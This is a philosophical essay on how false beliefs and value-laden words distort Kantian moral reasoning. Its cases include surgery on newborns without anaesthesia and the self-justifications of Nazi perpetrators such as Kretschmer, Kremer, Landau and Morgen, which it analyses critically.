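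Anand and Hickey collected many findings that together make the case against his belief about pain. The argument from myelin was weak because adults' pain signals also travel along fibres with little or no myelin. Signals travel more slowly in a newborn's nerves, but over a shorter distance. Newborns undergoing surgery with minimal anaesthesia had stress responses three to five times as great as those of adults, though shorter. Trained observers could reliably tell a baby's cries of pain from cries of hunger or fear. In one randomised study of circumcision without anaesthetic, 90% of the babies behaved differently for more than 22 hours afterwards, compared with 16% of uncircumcised babies. A similar study found no such changes in babies given a local anaesthetic.

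None of these findings is conclusive, since a sceptic could attribute each of them to reflexes. But we would expect them if newborns feel pain, and the sceptic has to explain why painkillers make so much difference if newborns feel no pain.

### The same maxim with true beliefs

Suppose the surgeon now has true beliefs about both the pain and the drugs. His old maxim fails before he generalises it. He was leaving out the anaesthetic to protect the baby, and he now knows that doing so does not protect the baby, so the maxim is no longer rational even from his own point of view. To carry on as before, he needs another reason, for example that operating without anaesthetic is simpler.

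The new maxim is to save trouble by operating without adequate pain relief on a paralysed baby who will feel it. The surgeon can conceive of a world in which every surgeon does this. But he cannot will that world if he does not know whether he will be the surgeon or the baby, because he might be the one cut open, paralysed and in agony, for a small convenience. Rawls does not list freedom from severe pain among the true human needs, but it is hard to see how the list could leave it out.

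Herman would reach this verdict slightly differently. According to *Murder and Violence in Kantian Ethics*, she distinguishes coercive violence, which is an attempt to control what the victim wills, from violence that only obstructs the victim. A maxim of coercive violence cannot be a law for everyone, because people could not then reliably act for reasons of their own. A maxim of non-coercive violence could be a law for everyone, but nobody could consistently will it, since people need working bodies to act effectively. The surgeon is not trying to control the baby's will, so his maxim would fail in the second way. The paper objects that Herman's account seems to treat killing as less serious than deception, and proposes that all violence violates a strict duty to respect the body on which rational agency depends.

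On both accounts, violence is wrong because of its effect on a person's agency. They therefore apply poorly to newborns, who have little agency yet. Doctors who said that babies would not remember the pain could also use these accounts in their defense, because an hour of agony that left no trace might not damage the baby's later agency. Rawls's version handles this better. A surgeon who might be the baby would refuse the agony whether or not he expected to remember it, just as most adults would refuse an operation with a drug that only erased their memory of it.

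The verdict is less clear if the surgeon corrects only one of his beliefs:

| | He thinks the drugs are very dangerous | He thinks the drugs are reasonably safe |
|---|---|---|
| **He thinks newborns barely feel pain** | Passes | Passes, since he thinks the drugs are unnecessary |
| **He thinks newborns feel severe pain** | Passes if the danger seems great enough | Fails |

Before doctors began using ether in the 1840s, surgeons cut into conscious adults because they had nothing better to offer, and we do not usually accuse them of lacking respect for their patients. A surgeon who knew that newborns felt pain, but sincerely believed that anesthetics would probably kill them, could reason the same way. So correcting one of a society's false beliefs may not change the verdict if another also supports it.

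*Paediatric anaesthetists' perceptions of neonatal and infant pain* (1988) reports on a questionnaire sent to the 66 members of the Association of Paediatric Anaesthetists in Britain and Ireland, of whom 60 replied. Most believed that even newborns feel pain, but they were reluctant to prescribe painkillers. *Neonatal pain perception, management and review of practises among medical workers*, a later study from Nigeria, says that only 13% of the respondents to the 1988 survey thought newborns felt no pain. The survey appeared more than a year after the trial, so it may not show what anaesthetists believed in 1980. Still, it suggests that ignorance about pain was only part of the explanation. Some of these doctors may have overestimated the danger of the drugs, and others may never have asked themselves whether the practice was justified.

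The surgeon could try to protect himself with the "unless" clause, the last part of Rawls's form. His maxim would then be to operate without anaesthetic unless the baby would suffer badly. This is a good maxim, and a fully informed surgeon could adopt it word for word. But our surgeon thinks that newborns never suffer badly, so he never applies the exception. His false belief now affects how he applies the maxim instead of what the maxim says, and the baby is no better off.

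### Kahn on the gap between the test and the law

The surgeon used the test correctly and still did something wrong given the facts. Samuel Kahn (2014), in *The Interconnection of Willing and Believing in Kant's and Kantian Ethics*, argues that this can happen because Kant treated two principles as one. The first requires people to conform their actions to universal law. The second requires them to act only in such a way that they could will their maxim to become a universal law. Kant moves from one to the other within a single sentence of the *Groundwork*, but only the second mentions willing.

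Kahn argues that what a person can will depends on what she believes. Thomas Hobbes, for example, willed to square the circle, which is impossible, and he could will it because he did not believe it was impossible. Whether a person's maxim passes the test depends on what she can will, so it also depends on her beliefs. But whether the maxim conforms to universal law does not depend on her beliefs, so a maxim can pass the test and still violate the law.

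Kahn's main example is Kant's maxim of committing suicide from self-love when one expects more pain than pleasure from life. Kant thought this maxim could not be a law of nature because he believed the purpose of self-love is to further life. Someone who shares that belief will find a contradiction in using self-love to end a life. But someone who believes its purpose is to gain pleasure and avoid pain will find no contradiction and can will the maxim as a law. The example is not ideal, because many people today would deny that self-love has a natural purpose, in which case neither belief is true. The newborn case supports Kahn better, since there is a plain fact about whether a baby is in pain.

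Kahn holds that there is a fact about whether the surgeon can will his maxim, so the surgeon cannot make it pass just by convincing himself that it does. He could get this wrong, for example by overlooking something he already believes. But the fact depends partly on his beliefs about babies, so nobody can work out the result of the test from his maxim and circumstances alone. Kahn also considers the objection that forming a belief is itself an act, which a person could test like any other. He replies that once she has formed the belief, it will affect what she can will, whether or not she was at fault in forming it.

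A more serious objection is that Kant had rational willing in mind. Kahn explains this with an example. Someone says she wants to go to the lounge because she thinks there is leftover Halloween candy there. Her friend knows the candy is now in the copy room and tells her she really wants to go to the copy room. Similarly, a Kantian could say that the surgeon wills his maxim but does not rationally will it, because he is mistaken about what he is doing. If the test concerns only what people can rationally will, the surgeon's false beliefs cannot help his maxim pass.

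Kahn replies that this would make the test circular. The test is supposed to show what a person can rationally will, so we cannot use an independent idea of rational willing to decide what passes it.

His reply works against anyone who uses "rational" to mean "permitted by the test". But the friend in the candy example only corrects a belief about where the candy is, which does not require a theory of rational willing. A Kantian could similarly hold that a maxim passes only if a person who knew the facts could will it. This requirement is not circular, and it would close the gap between the test and the law. But the surgeon could not use it, because he would have to know what newborns feel to find out whether his maxim passed. If he knew that, the ordinary test would have served him just as well.

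Rawls's requirement that beliefs be rational in the circumstances is a compromise that people can apply. The surgeon can ask whether his evidence supports his beliefs about newborns. If it does, his act is right given the evidence, though not given the facts. Anand and Hickey note that textbooks on anaesthesia for children already recommended against operating on newborns in this way, so the surgeon's evidence in 1980 may not have justified his confidence. But the textbooks could have been wrong too, leaving him no better evidence to consult.

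Kahn finds a parallel gap in the humanity formulation. Kant held that rational nature exists as an end in itself, and he also told people to treat humanity always as an end. Kahn compares a person who misunderstands the object of that instruction to a speaker who misuses a word and so says something she didn't mean. The surgeon means to respect the baby by sparing it a risk, but he hurts it. Kahn suggests that a Kantian could close the gap, for example by holding that people who follow their conscience are guiltless, but this would clear the surgeon of guilt without protecting the baby.

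### When the false belief is part of a word

Anand and his colleagues could test what doctors believed about newborns because doctors had stated it. People find it much harder to check a belief that is implied by the words they use to describe a situation.

Some ordinary medical words can bring a false belief into the test. Doctors called the combination of nitrous oxide and curare "anaesthesia", and so did the researchers testing whether it was adequate. A surgeon who thinks of the baby as anaesthetised will test a maxim of operating on anaesthetised babies, and nobody would object to that. If he calls a baby's flinch at a needle a reflex, he has already dismissed the possibility that the needle hurts. In either case, he does not have to think "This baby feels no pain", so he has no particular reason to wonder whether it is true.

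Thick terms also express a judgement. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), the British philosopher Bernard Williams called such concepts both world-guided and action-guiding. Whether a man has committed treachery depends on what he did, but people who call his act treachery normally also think there was a reason not to do it.

Williams thought that people could have real ethical knowledge through thick concepts, which he did not see as mistaken in themselves. His example was an imagined "hypertraditional" society, whose members hardly ever reflect on their ethical concepts. They apply these concepts carefully and withdraw a judgement if they learn that they had the facts wrong. An outsider could come to understand how they use a word without being willing to use it himself. Williams also thought that reflection could destroy their knowledge, because people who begin to doubt a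 concept may stop using it and then can no longer make the judgements they once knew to be true.

Even if Williams was right about this, his account explains how people can be scrupulous and still be badly misled. They constantly correct one another, but only about whether a word applies. Someone might object that a neighbour was not treacherous, because he had never promised anything. This objection is part of the practice, and it gives the others no reason to ask whether they should have a word that groups these acts together and condemns them.

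Michael Dummett's *Frege: Philosophy of Language* (1973) gives a simple example of a word with a false belief built into it. "Boche" was an abusive word for Germans during the First World War. Speakers applied it to anyone who was German, and inferred that the person was barbarous and more prone to cruelty than other Europeans. They therefore accepted an inference from "He is German" to "He is cruel", although they might never have stated it or looked for evidence. Suppose an officer's maxim is to keep captured Boches in chains to protect his men. The circumstances in his maxim appear accurate, because the prisoners really are German. When he reaches Rawls's fourth step and asks what would happen if every officer did this, he imagines guards who are safe from dangerous men. Nazi racial terms supported inferences of the same kind.

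People also cannot get rid of such a belief by denying that the word applies. Pekka Väyrynen illustrates this with the word "lewd" in *The Lewd, the Rude and the Nasty* (2013). Someone who sees nothing wrong with open displays of sexuality will not want to call a show lewd. But she will also hesitate to say that it is not lewd, or to ask whether it is, because either would still suggest that a more explicit show would have been bad. According to a well-known story, when a lawyer asked Oscar Wilde in court whether something he had written was blasphemous, Wilde answered that the word was not one of his.

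Philosophers disagree about why this happens. Many think that the evaluation is part of what a thick term means. Väyrynen argues that it is usually something speakers convey by using the term, not part of its meaning. If he is right, people could in time use a word like "lewd" to describe without condemning. If the others are right, anyone who rejects the condemnation ought to follow Wilde and give up the word. The two views have much the same result for someone about to test a maxim, because as long as the people around her use the word to condemn, she will probably hear it as a condemnation and reason accordingly.

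The word "unchaste" had practical effects of this kind in American courts. In *State v. Sibley* (1895), the Supreme Court of Missouri treated it as common knowledge that a bad reputation for chastity counts against a woman's truthfulness but not a man's. Because the judges put this belief in writing, other people could dispute it. But a juror who heard that a witness was unchaste could have trusted her less without ever thinking that sexual experience makes women dishonest. A lawyer who protested that she was chaste would have defended the witness but left the juror's belief unchanged.

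The juror could do better by describing the witness's conduct in plainer words. Suppose his maxim is to disregard the evidence of unchaste women in order to reach a true verdict. If the witness once lived with a man she was not married to, he can replace "unchaste" with that description. He then has to explain why disregarding her evidence would help him reach a true verdict. The only answer is that women who have done this lie more than others, which is an empirical premise, and he can ask what evidence there is for it. Rawls's form of the maxim makes the juror explain this connection because it includes the agent's end as well as the action and the circumstances.

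Williams and John McDowell, another British philosopher, doubted that people can always make such replacements. They thought that nobody could find a neutral description that fits exactly the cases a thick term fits, because someone who didn't understand the term's evaluative point would not know how to apply it to new cases. This is a problem for philosophers who want to define thick terms by splitting them into a description and an evaluation, but less of one for the juror, who only needs to say what this witness did and doesn't need a description that covers every unchaste woman.

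But he won't try to replace the word unless he suspects it. He learned it as a child, probably from the same people who taught him that lying and hurting others are wrong, and he has heard sensible people use it all his life. If he asks the other jurors whether he has judged the witness fairly, they will consider whether she is really unchaste.

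## How did moral reasoning fail among perpetrators in Nazi Germany?

Adolf Eichmann organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps as an officer in the SS, the Nazi force that ran them. After his capture, he told an Israeli police interrogator that he had long since made Kant's Categorical Imperative his own norm, and at his trial in Jerusalem in 1961 he stated it fairly accurately. The philosopher Hannah Arendt, who reported on the trial in *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963), noticed that he was proud of never having made exceptions for Jews with influential friends. He saw this as proof that he had acted from duty and not from inclination.

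Kant's test requires more than applying a rule to everyone alike. Eichmann would have had to ask whether he could will a world of such deportations without knowing whether he would be on one of the trains. There is little sign that he did this, although he could recite the test. Arendt reported his admission that he had stopped living by Kant's principles when he began carrying out the Final Solution, the plan to murder the Jews of Europe.

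Pauer-Studer and Velleman take two ideas from Arendt. The first is that Eichmann never realised what he was doing. He complained at length to his interrogator, a German Jew, about never rising above lieutenant colonel, and apparently expected sympathy. He also said that he wanted to make peace with his former enemies, although they had only ever been his victims. The second is that the Nazis turned the moral order upside down without abolishing it, because they kept talking about duty, honour and loyalty.

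Arendt's portrait of Eichmann is controversial, and Pauer-Studer and Velleman base their own case on three less senior men who left letters or diaries. They argue that these men could keep their abstract moral principles while their society's interpretation of those principles became distorted. The men had learned to misread their situations and to misunderstand what ideas such as respect and equal consideration required of them.

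### Kretschmer's letters

Karl Kretschmer was a pharmacist who joined the Nazi Party only in 1939. The SS rejected him because he did not meet the requirements of an ideology course. In August 1942 he went to the Russian front, where he served in a unit that carried out mass shootings. He wrote to his wife that the sight of the dead, including women and children, was not very cheering, but that Germans were fighting for the survival of their people. He thought the bombing of German cities showed what the enemy would do if it became strong enough. He called the war a Jewish war and said the Jews were therefore the first to feel it.

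Kretschmer was repeating propaganda. In March 1942 Hitler had alleged a Jewish conspiracy to annihilate all of Europe, and in June his propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, declared that the Jewish race would be exterminated in retaliation for the air raids. Such speeches rested on the doctrine that nature ties each person's fate to that of a race, and that races must destroy one another or perish. Pauer-Studer and Velleman argue that this doctrine changed what equal consideration meant, so that Kretschmer could think of Germans and Jews as equals in a struggle who owed each other only the respect of mortal enemies.

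This belief is used in Kant's test at the last of Rawls's four steps, as one of the supposed laws of nature. Suppose Kretschmer's maxim was to destroy a people that would otherwise destroy his own. If he imagined everyone acting on it, he would be imagining the world he thought he already lived in.

Kretschmer did have doubts. In October he mentioned "stupid thoughts" about what the Germans were doing in Russia, but then took the phrase back. He decided that his inability to stand the sight of dead people was a weakness, best cured by doing it more often until it became a habit. He also assured his family that he was "not shooting immoderately". Pauer-Studer and Velleman compare this with Aristotle's advice to find a mean between two extremes and make it a habit. Kretschmer's mean lay between sadism and his own conscience, so finding it did not help him act rightly.

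Kretschmer knew that killing people needed a justification, and he had one. Unlike Herman's morally naive person, he had not missed the question.

### Would a real war have permitted the shootings?

Lewis's thought experiment about witches applies here too. If a Jewish enemy really had been waging a war to exterminate the Germans, the Germans would have been entitled to fight the people attacking them. But a soldier in a just war may not shoot prisoners or children, and most of the people these units killed could not have fought anyone.

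In the summer of 1942, before Reserve Police Battalion 101 shot Jewish women and children in Poland, its commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, tried to justify the killing to his men. He told them to remember that the enemy was killing German women and children with bombs. But shooting children in Poland did not stop any bombers. And if bombing children was a crime, as Trapp evidently thought, he could not defend his own side's killing of children by pointing out that the enemy killed children too.

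Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, defended killing Jewish children by telling Nazi leaders in October 1943 that they would grow up to take revenge. Even if this were true, shooting a small child for what he might do twenty years later would not be self-defence. The Nazis had also considered an alternative to killing, since their official policy until 1941 was to expel the Jews. In a memorandum of May 1940, Himmler rejected the physical extermination of a people as "un-German and impossible". He was already planning to remove every Jew from German territory, so he could hold the regime's view of the Jews and still rule out extermination.

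Other Germans still distinguished between soldiers and civilians. Felix Landau, the third of the three men, criticised an army major in his diary for saying that the Jews were under the army's protection. Pauer-Studer and Velleman say that, given the lie that the races were at war, equal respect could only mean respect between combatants. This concedes too much, because soldiers who respect one another as combatants also recognise that some people are not combatants.

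To conclude from a war of races that infants could be shot, Kretschmer also had to assume that everyone born into the enemy people may be killed as an enemy. This assumption is moral, but Nazi vocabulary made it look factual. Calling a child a *Volksfeind*, "enemy of the people", both described and condemned the child on the basis of ancestry alone.

### Kremer's diary

Johann Paul Kremer, an anatomist at the University of Münster, served as a doctor at Auschwitz for three months in 1942, when he was 58. He had published a paper arguing that deformities caused by injury could be inherited. This contradicted Nazi racial doctrine, and he later lost a professorship because of it. When he learned of the loss in January 1943, he compared himself to Galileo and wrote that there was no Aryan or Jewish science, "only true or false science". He was a party member and boasted of having joined before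 his colleagues. But his diary contains no hatred of Jews and no suggestion that they threatened Germany.

Kremer attended 14 gassings, in which the SS murdered more than 10,000 people. His job was to wait nearby in case the gas overcame any of the guards. After the first, he wrote that Dante's *Inferno* seemed almost a comedy by comparison, and he called another "the most horrible of all horrors". He kept count of the gassings alongside notes on the weather. He also studied the effects of starvation. He picked out emaciated prisoners whom the camp's doctors had condemned, and asked them on the dissecting table how much weight they had lost. An orderly then killed them with an injection, and Kremer kept samples of their organs. After the war, he told interrogators that he had never given a lethal injection himself.

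Pauer-Studer and Velleman suggest that Kremer got used to all this by thinking of himself as a doctor and a scientist. They rely on the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton's interviews with former SS doctors. When newcomers to Auschwitz objected that choosing prisoners for the gas chambers was no job for a doctor, colleagues replied that army doctors also have to select among the wounded. Some doctors called the gassing a form of therapy, at first as a joke and later in earnest. Others argued that overcrowding would cause epidemics, so the camp should admit fewer of the new arrivals and kill the rest.

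The comparison with army doctors fails because a doctor who cannot treat everyone does not kill the patients he passes over. The argument about epidemics is more troubling because its premise was true. Overcrowded camps did breed disease, but the SS had overcrowded them. Rolf-Heinz Höppner, an SS official in occupied Poland, reasoned similarly in July 1941 when he warned Eichmann that there might not be enough food for all the Jews that winter. He suggested that it might be most humane to use "a quick-acting agent" to kill those who could not work, but the Germans controlled the food. Someone who checked these premises might have found them accurate, because the perpetrators had made them true. He needed to ask who had created the emergency and whether they could end it without killing anyone.

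Other doctors spoke of triage and therapy, but Kremer's diary does not show that he thought in those terms. It does show him treating prisoners as "fresh material" for research, which is enough to support the claim that professional interest crowded out moral questions. He recorded his horror at the gassings several times but never asked whether he was entitled to take part in them.

### Landau's diary

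Felix Landau, an Austrian, joined the Nazi youth movement at 15 and took part in the failed coup of 1934, in which Nazis killed the Austrian chancellor, Engelbert Dollfuss. In the summer of 1941 he volunteered for one of the mobile units that shot Jews and Poles behind the eastern front. He wrote at the start that he had little inclination to shoot defenceless people, "even if they are only Jews", and would have preferred honest combat.

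Landau knew that his victims were human beings. The killers had begun to bury a wounded man when he called out to them to shoot faster, and Landau asked in his diary, "What is a human being?" On another day he watched prisoners digging their own graves and guessed that each still hoped to escape. He found it strange that he felt no pity. He then remembered facing machine guns during the coup, when he had thought he was too young to die but had put the thought aside.

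But he mostly wrote about work. He described cleaning one day, then shooting people and rearranging their bodies with a pickaxe, then cleaning again the next day. He noted that everyone admired a building plan he had drawn. After he had twenty Jewish labourers shot for refusing to work, he was pleased that everything ran smoothly. On a day when he helped kill more than 300 people, he complained that there was too little fighting. Pauer-Studer and Velleman conclude that he judged himself as a labourer would, by whether he had done a good day's work.

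They also say that he had barely absorbed Nazi ideology, which is hard to accept because he had been a Nazi since his teens, reminded a colleague that the state had race laws, and wanted the major who protected Jews to be arrested. But he described the victims as defenceless and did not call them dangerous to defend the shootings. A maxim about shooting them ought to include the fact that they were defenceless. Remembering the coup even put him briefly in their position, as Kant's test would have done, but he used the memory to explain to himself why he need not feel anything.

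### False beliefs and unsuitable roles

Pauer-Studer and Velleman conclude from these cases that a society's articulation of morality can go wrong in two ways. It can rest on false beliefs about the community's circumstances, such as the belief in a war of races, or it can fail to offer people a workable understanding of their place in social life. Kremer and Landau could not make sense of what the regime had assigned them to do, so they fell back on the familiar roles of doctor and workman, whose standards did not fit the situation.

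Of the three men, only Kretschmer clearly made the factual mistake of believing in a Jewish conspiracy. If someone had convinced him that there was none, he would have lost his main justification. Kremer had never relied on that belief, and Landau does not seem to have needed it. True beliefs would therefore not have been enough to protect these men or their victims.

Kremer and Landau do not seem to have been mistaken about what they were doing. Kremer, for example, may have believed that he was practising medicine, but he knew what happened in the gas chambers and heard the people inside fighting for their lives. His difficulty is closer to Anscombe's problem of relevant descriptions, since "attending as the doctor on duty" was a true description of what he did. O'Neill proposed testing the agent's own description, but this does not help if he sincerely thinks of himself in that way. Professional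 standards make the problem worse, because he can be conscientious about meeting them.

Pauer-Studer and Velleman think Herman's theory has no adequate remedy for either mistake. If people need a social articulation of the Moral Law before they can apply it, they cannot easily use the Moral Law to decide which articulations are sound. Normally a community works this out by discussion, but the regime had left no room for that. Herman replied that these men had a richer culture to draw on.

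Prusak (2024), in *Distortions of Normativity in the Church's Sexual Abuse Scandal*, applies their analysis to Catholic clergy who abused children. He uses the psychologist Marie Keenan's interviews with seven priests and two religious brothers. These men knew they had sinned, and they confessed it. But they thought of the sin as a breach of chastity and judged its seriousness by how far the sexual act had gone, so they hardly considered the child. After confession their guilt eased, and some abused children again.

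This supports the idea that people can leave out what matters most without holding a false belief about the world. It also shows that a correct verdict may not be enough, since the priests concluded that their conduct was wrong for a reason that had little to do with the person they had hurt. Prusak notes that the philosophers Matthew Talbert and Jessica Wolfendale have applied the same analysis to war crimes, including the My Lai massacre and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib.

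### What did the killers believe?

Three men are a small sample, and each had reasons to present himself favourably. Kretschmer was writing to a family he wanted to reassure, and Kremer explained many of his diary entries to interrogators after the war. They also had motives unrelated to morality. Kremer wrote that men competed to attend gassings for the extra vodka, cigarettes and sausage. Kretschmer told his wife that he could not say no, that his comrades had thought his predecessor a coward, and that the posting let him provide well for his family. Kretschmer's letters don't show whether he killed because he believed in a war of races or welcomed that belief because he was going to kill anyway.

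Historians have the same difficulty on a larger scale. In *Ordinary Men*, Christopher Browning studied Trapp's police battalion, mostly through statements its members made to prosecutors in the 1960s. Before the battalion's first massacre, Trapp offered to excuse men who did not feel up to the task, but only about a dozen of some 500 accepted at once. Browning attributed much of this to conformity and deference to authority. He thought the men had come to see Jews as part of the enemy, even if they had not consciously adopted the regime's antisemitism. Daniel Goldhagen, who used many of the same records for *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996), argued that they killed willingly because they shared a hatred of Jews that had long been common in Germany. Men facing prosecution had an obvious reason to play down such hatred, so it is hard to tell from the records which explanation is right.

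If Browning is right, false beliefs explain less than Kretschmer's letters suggest, since a man who shoots because his comrades are shooting may never examine his maxim. Goldhagen's account makes false beliefs more important, but the hatred it describes is more than a belief and might have persisted even if the perpetrators had been better informed.

The evidence is stronger that the regime presented itself as moral. The historian Claudia Koonz, whom Prusak quotes, describes Hitler's "rhetoric of virtue" and his skill at appearing morally upright. Ian Kershaw, Hitler's biographer, found that many Germans saw him as a defender of normal values against the powerful. This fits Pauer-Studer and Velleman's claim that the Nazis distorted morality rather than discarding it, though public opinion of Hitler does little to explain why particular men carried out shootings.

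*The Significance of Dehumanization* (Steizinger, 2018) reviews later research on camp guards, shooters and other low- and mid-ranking killers. Few were committed ideologues at first, but they increasingly adopted the ideology as the killing went on. For many, then, the false beliefs may have grown along with the conduct they were supposed to justify. Steizinger also argues that Nazi ideology was never a single doctrine. Some Nazis understood race as biological, while the party ideologue Alfred Rosenberg thought of it as a kind of soul, which he said the Jews lacked. This weakens the case for treating Kremer as an outsider to the ideology, because someone could reject Nazi biology and still accept much of the rest.

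Scholars also disagree about whether the killers saw their victims as less than human. The social psychologist Johannes Lang, in *Questioning Dehumanization* (2010), doubted that mass violence depends on this. He pointed to the cruelty of the camps, since a guard who humiliates a prisoner seems to recognise that the prisoner has a mind. Landau's diary partly supports Lang. Steizinger, however, holds that propaganda depicting Jews as parasites did affect how perpetrators thought. Storch (2025), in *Revisiting Dehumanization through the Lens of Ideology*, treats dehumanisation as a process that varies between people. On that view, the moments when Landau recognised his victims as human do not show that he never dehumanised them.

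Landry, Orr and Mere (2022), in *Dehumanization and mass violence*, studied words for mental states in Nazi propaganda from 1927 to 1945. In the years before the Holocaust, propagandists increasingly denied that Jews had basic human mental experiences. After it began, they credited Jews with a greater capacity to plan and act. Landry and colleagues tentatively suggest that the propagandists were demonizing Jews. This portrayal resembles the scheming enemy in Kretschmer's letters, and someone can believe it without doubting that the enemy has a mind.

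### Konrad Morgen, a judge in the SS

Pauer-Studer and Velleman later wrote a book about Konrad Morgen, a judge in the courts that the SS ran for its own members. He had lost an earlier post as a civil judge because he refused to agree to a verdict he thought was politically slanted. In 1943 he began investigating corruption in the concentration camps. His investigation led to the arrest of Karl Otto Koch, a former commandant of Buchenwald, whom an SS court later condemned to death. Morgen also sought a warrant to arrest Eichmann over stolen jewels.

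Morgen had inspected the gas chambers at Auschwitz and knew what they were for. But Hitler had ordered the gassings, and Hitler's orders counted as law, so Morgen concluded that he could not prosecute them. He charged Koch with embezzlement and with killing two prisoners without orders. Morgen testified in Frankfurt in 1964 that his first "real shock" at Auschwitz had come in the guardroom, though he knew that the SS had gassed several thousand people the night before. SS men were lying drunk on couches while young Jewish women served them potato pancakes, and the men and women were addressing each other by the familiar *du*.

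Morgen made both mistakes that Pauer-Studer and Velleman describe. Fried writes in *A Conscience in Hell*, a review of the book, that Morgen accepted Himmler's claim that the Jews had set out to destroy the Germans. In the speech that Fried quotes, Himmler told the SS that they had a moral right to kill the Jews but no right to take so much as a cigarette from them. Morgen also kept following the rules of a judge's role after that role had lost its point. He told an American interrogator that he did not know why he was in prison, since he had investigated war crimes just as the Americans were doing. Pauer-Studer (2012), in *Law and Morality under Evil Conditions*, argues that nobody can do a judge's work in a system whose highest judge orders mass murder.

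Pauer-Studer doubts that morality alone can separate a decent legal system from a perverted one, because Morgen cared about honesty, decency and resistance to corruption, which are real virtues. Nazi jurists had wanted to unite law with morality, which allowed the state to demand inner loyalty as well as obedience. She would rather rely on requirements that people can state without moral language, for example that laws be public, predictable, consistent and not retroactive.

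These requirements would have made secret orders to kill unlawful, but they would not have ruled out murder by published statute. Fried similarly doubts that the killing would have failed if the regime had announced it, and he wonders whether Morgen made the regime more effective by rooting out theft and disorder. Morality separates Morgen's court from a decent one easily if it includes the principle that nobody may murder innocent people. Morgen's virtues misled him because he could exercise them without applying that principle to the gas chambers.

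Scholars disagree about how much of Morgen's story to believe. At Nuremberg he said he had deliberately prosecuted unauthorised crimes in order to bring down the whole system of extermination. The historian Nikolaus Wachsmann calls his post-war testimony self-protective and full of shameless lies. In the foreword to the German edition of their book, *»Weil ich nun mal ein Gerechtigkeitsfanatiker bin«* ("Because I happen to be a fanatic for justice"), Pauer-Studer and Velleman reply that Wachsmann relied only on the Nuremberg testimony, which they agree contains distortions. They found that nearly everything Morgen said under later questioning matches the archives. Another historian, Rebecca Wittmann, suspects that Morgen was trying to avoid an investigation into his own conduct, but Pauer-Studer and Velleman know of no evidence that he had anything to hide.

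The archives can confirm whom Morgen prosecuted, but they are much weaker evidence of why, and his claim that he was fighting the exterminations depends largely on his own word. His remark about the guardroom is more reliable evidence of how he thought, because a man inventing a flattering past would have left it out.

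## Could people in such a society have known better, and are they to blame?

Herman discussed the Nazis only briefly in her 1993 book, and she did not treat their case as difficult. Pauer-Studer and Velleman quote her as denying that individual Nazis were "in no position to see" who was a person and who was not. She also denied that they were ignorant of what people may do to persons. In her view, they had not grown up in an impoverished culture and were not moral primitives, so they could have known better. Whether they are to blame is a further question, because people are often not to blame for not knowing things they could have found out.

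### Defective rules and invalid ones

Herman distinguished cultures whose rules of moral salience are defective from those whose rules are "deviant or blatantly invalid". She saw the rules as interpretations of respect for persons, so some could be better than others. Doctors who made every decision for their patients presumably had defective rules, since they meant to respect their patients but misunderstood what respect required. A rule that lets people kill their neighbours because of who their grandparents were shows those neighbours no respect, so it doesn't count as even a poor interpretation of it.

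Pauer-Studer and Velleman doubt that the Moral Law alone can tell these cases apart, because people learn what respect involves from the same rules they would be judging. They conclude that the Moral Law can give only limited help.

Limited resources may still be enough for extreme cases. Suppose a hospital tells its nurses to treat patients with dignity. Nurses from different countries may disagree about whether this means avoiding first names or letting relatives stay overnight, but none of them could think they were following the instruction if they left patients to die because of their religion. A principle can rule out some interpretations even if it cannot choose among the rest, so Herman's view is plausible for rules as bad as this.

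False beliefs make the line harder to see. If the nurses believed that every patient of a certain religion carried plague, they could lock those patients out and still think they were treating patients with dignity. The instruction cannot correct them, because it contains no information about plague. Similarly, Kretschmer's belief in a war of races let him think he respected the Jews as enemies. Shooting children would have been wrong even in such a war, so Herman was right to call such rules invalid. But to see this, Kretschmer would have had to separate the rule from the belief and question both, and the Moral Law would not have led him to do that.

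### Herman's reply

In correspondence that Pauer-Studer and Velleman print in a footnote, Herman told them that the remedy she had in mind was the Nazis' "richer culture fully capable of setting up a skeptical challenge to received views", not the Moral Law. She thought this culture was available enough to make the Nazis responsible for their false beliefs, which she called "quasi-empirical".

Kremer's life supports her reply. He took a doctorate in philosophy in Berlin in 1914 and was nearly fifty when Hitler came to power. He was also able to reject Nazi science when it contradicted his own research. Her reply is less convincing about Landau, who joined the Nazi youth movement at 15 and may have heard about the richer culture mainly from people who despised it.

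Even where the reply succeeds, it concerns responsibility more than reliability. Herman gives a reason to hold the perpetrators responsible for their beliefs, but she does not show that someone who started from those beliefs and tested his maxims conscientiously would have reached the right answer.

Some people did judge rightly, and Pauer-Studer and Velleman discuss them in another footnote. They quote Arendt's view that those who could still tell right from wrong judged each case for themselves, because the rules they had learned did not fit what was happening. Many people who rescued Jews declined to explain themselves in moral terms. One rescuer said he had decided nothing. When a man knocked on his door and said he was in danger, the rescuer asked him to stay, and the man stayed until the end of the war. Others said helping was simply the normal thing to do.

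The rescuers support Herman's view because they show that it was possible to see what mattered. But many of them lived in countries that Germany had occupied, and had not grown up with its propaganda. Their example also gives little support to the hope that a procedure of moral reasoning will protect people, because they do not seem to have used one. Relying on feelings was no safer than relying on rules. Arendt thought that Himmler had taught the killers to turn their pity towards themselves, so that they thought about the horrible things they had to watch instead of the horrible things they did.

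### The regress argument

Most philosophers accept that a mistake about the facts can excuse a person. In *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?*, Elizabeth Harman (2011) gives the example of Anne, who puts cyanide in Bill's coffee because she thinks it is sugar. If Anne is not to blame for that mistake, it seems she is not to blame for poisoning him.

Two American philosophers, Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen, developed this thought into an argument that most people who do wrong in ignorance are not to blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) explains it with the case of John, who works at a fitness centre and presses a button on the wall. He thinks it is a light switch, but it starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks her arm. The argument goes like this:

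1. John did not know he was doing anything wrong, so he is to blame for Mary's injury only if he is to blame for his ignorance.
2. People cannot decide at will what to believe. John is therefore to blame for his ignorance only if he is to blame for some earlier act that caused it, such as throwing away the instruction booklet unread.
3. He is to blame for throwing away the booklet only if he knew at the time that this was wrong, or if he is to blame for not knowing it.
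4. If he did not know it, we have to look for a still earlier act. The search ends only if John at some point did something that he fully believed he ought not to do.

Philosophers call it akrasia when someone acts against her own judgement in this way. Few mistakes seem to begin with such an act, and we can hardly ever tell whether a particular one did. So if the argument is sound, much of the blame we assign is unjustified.

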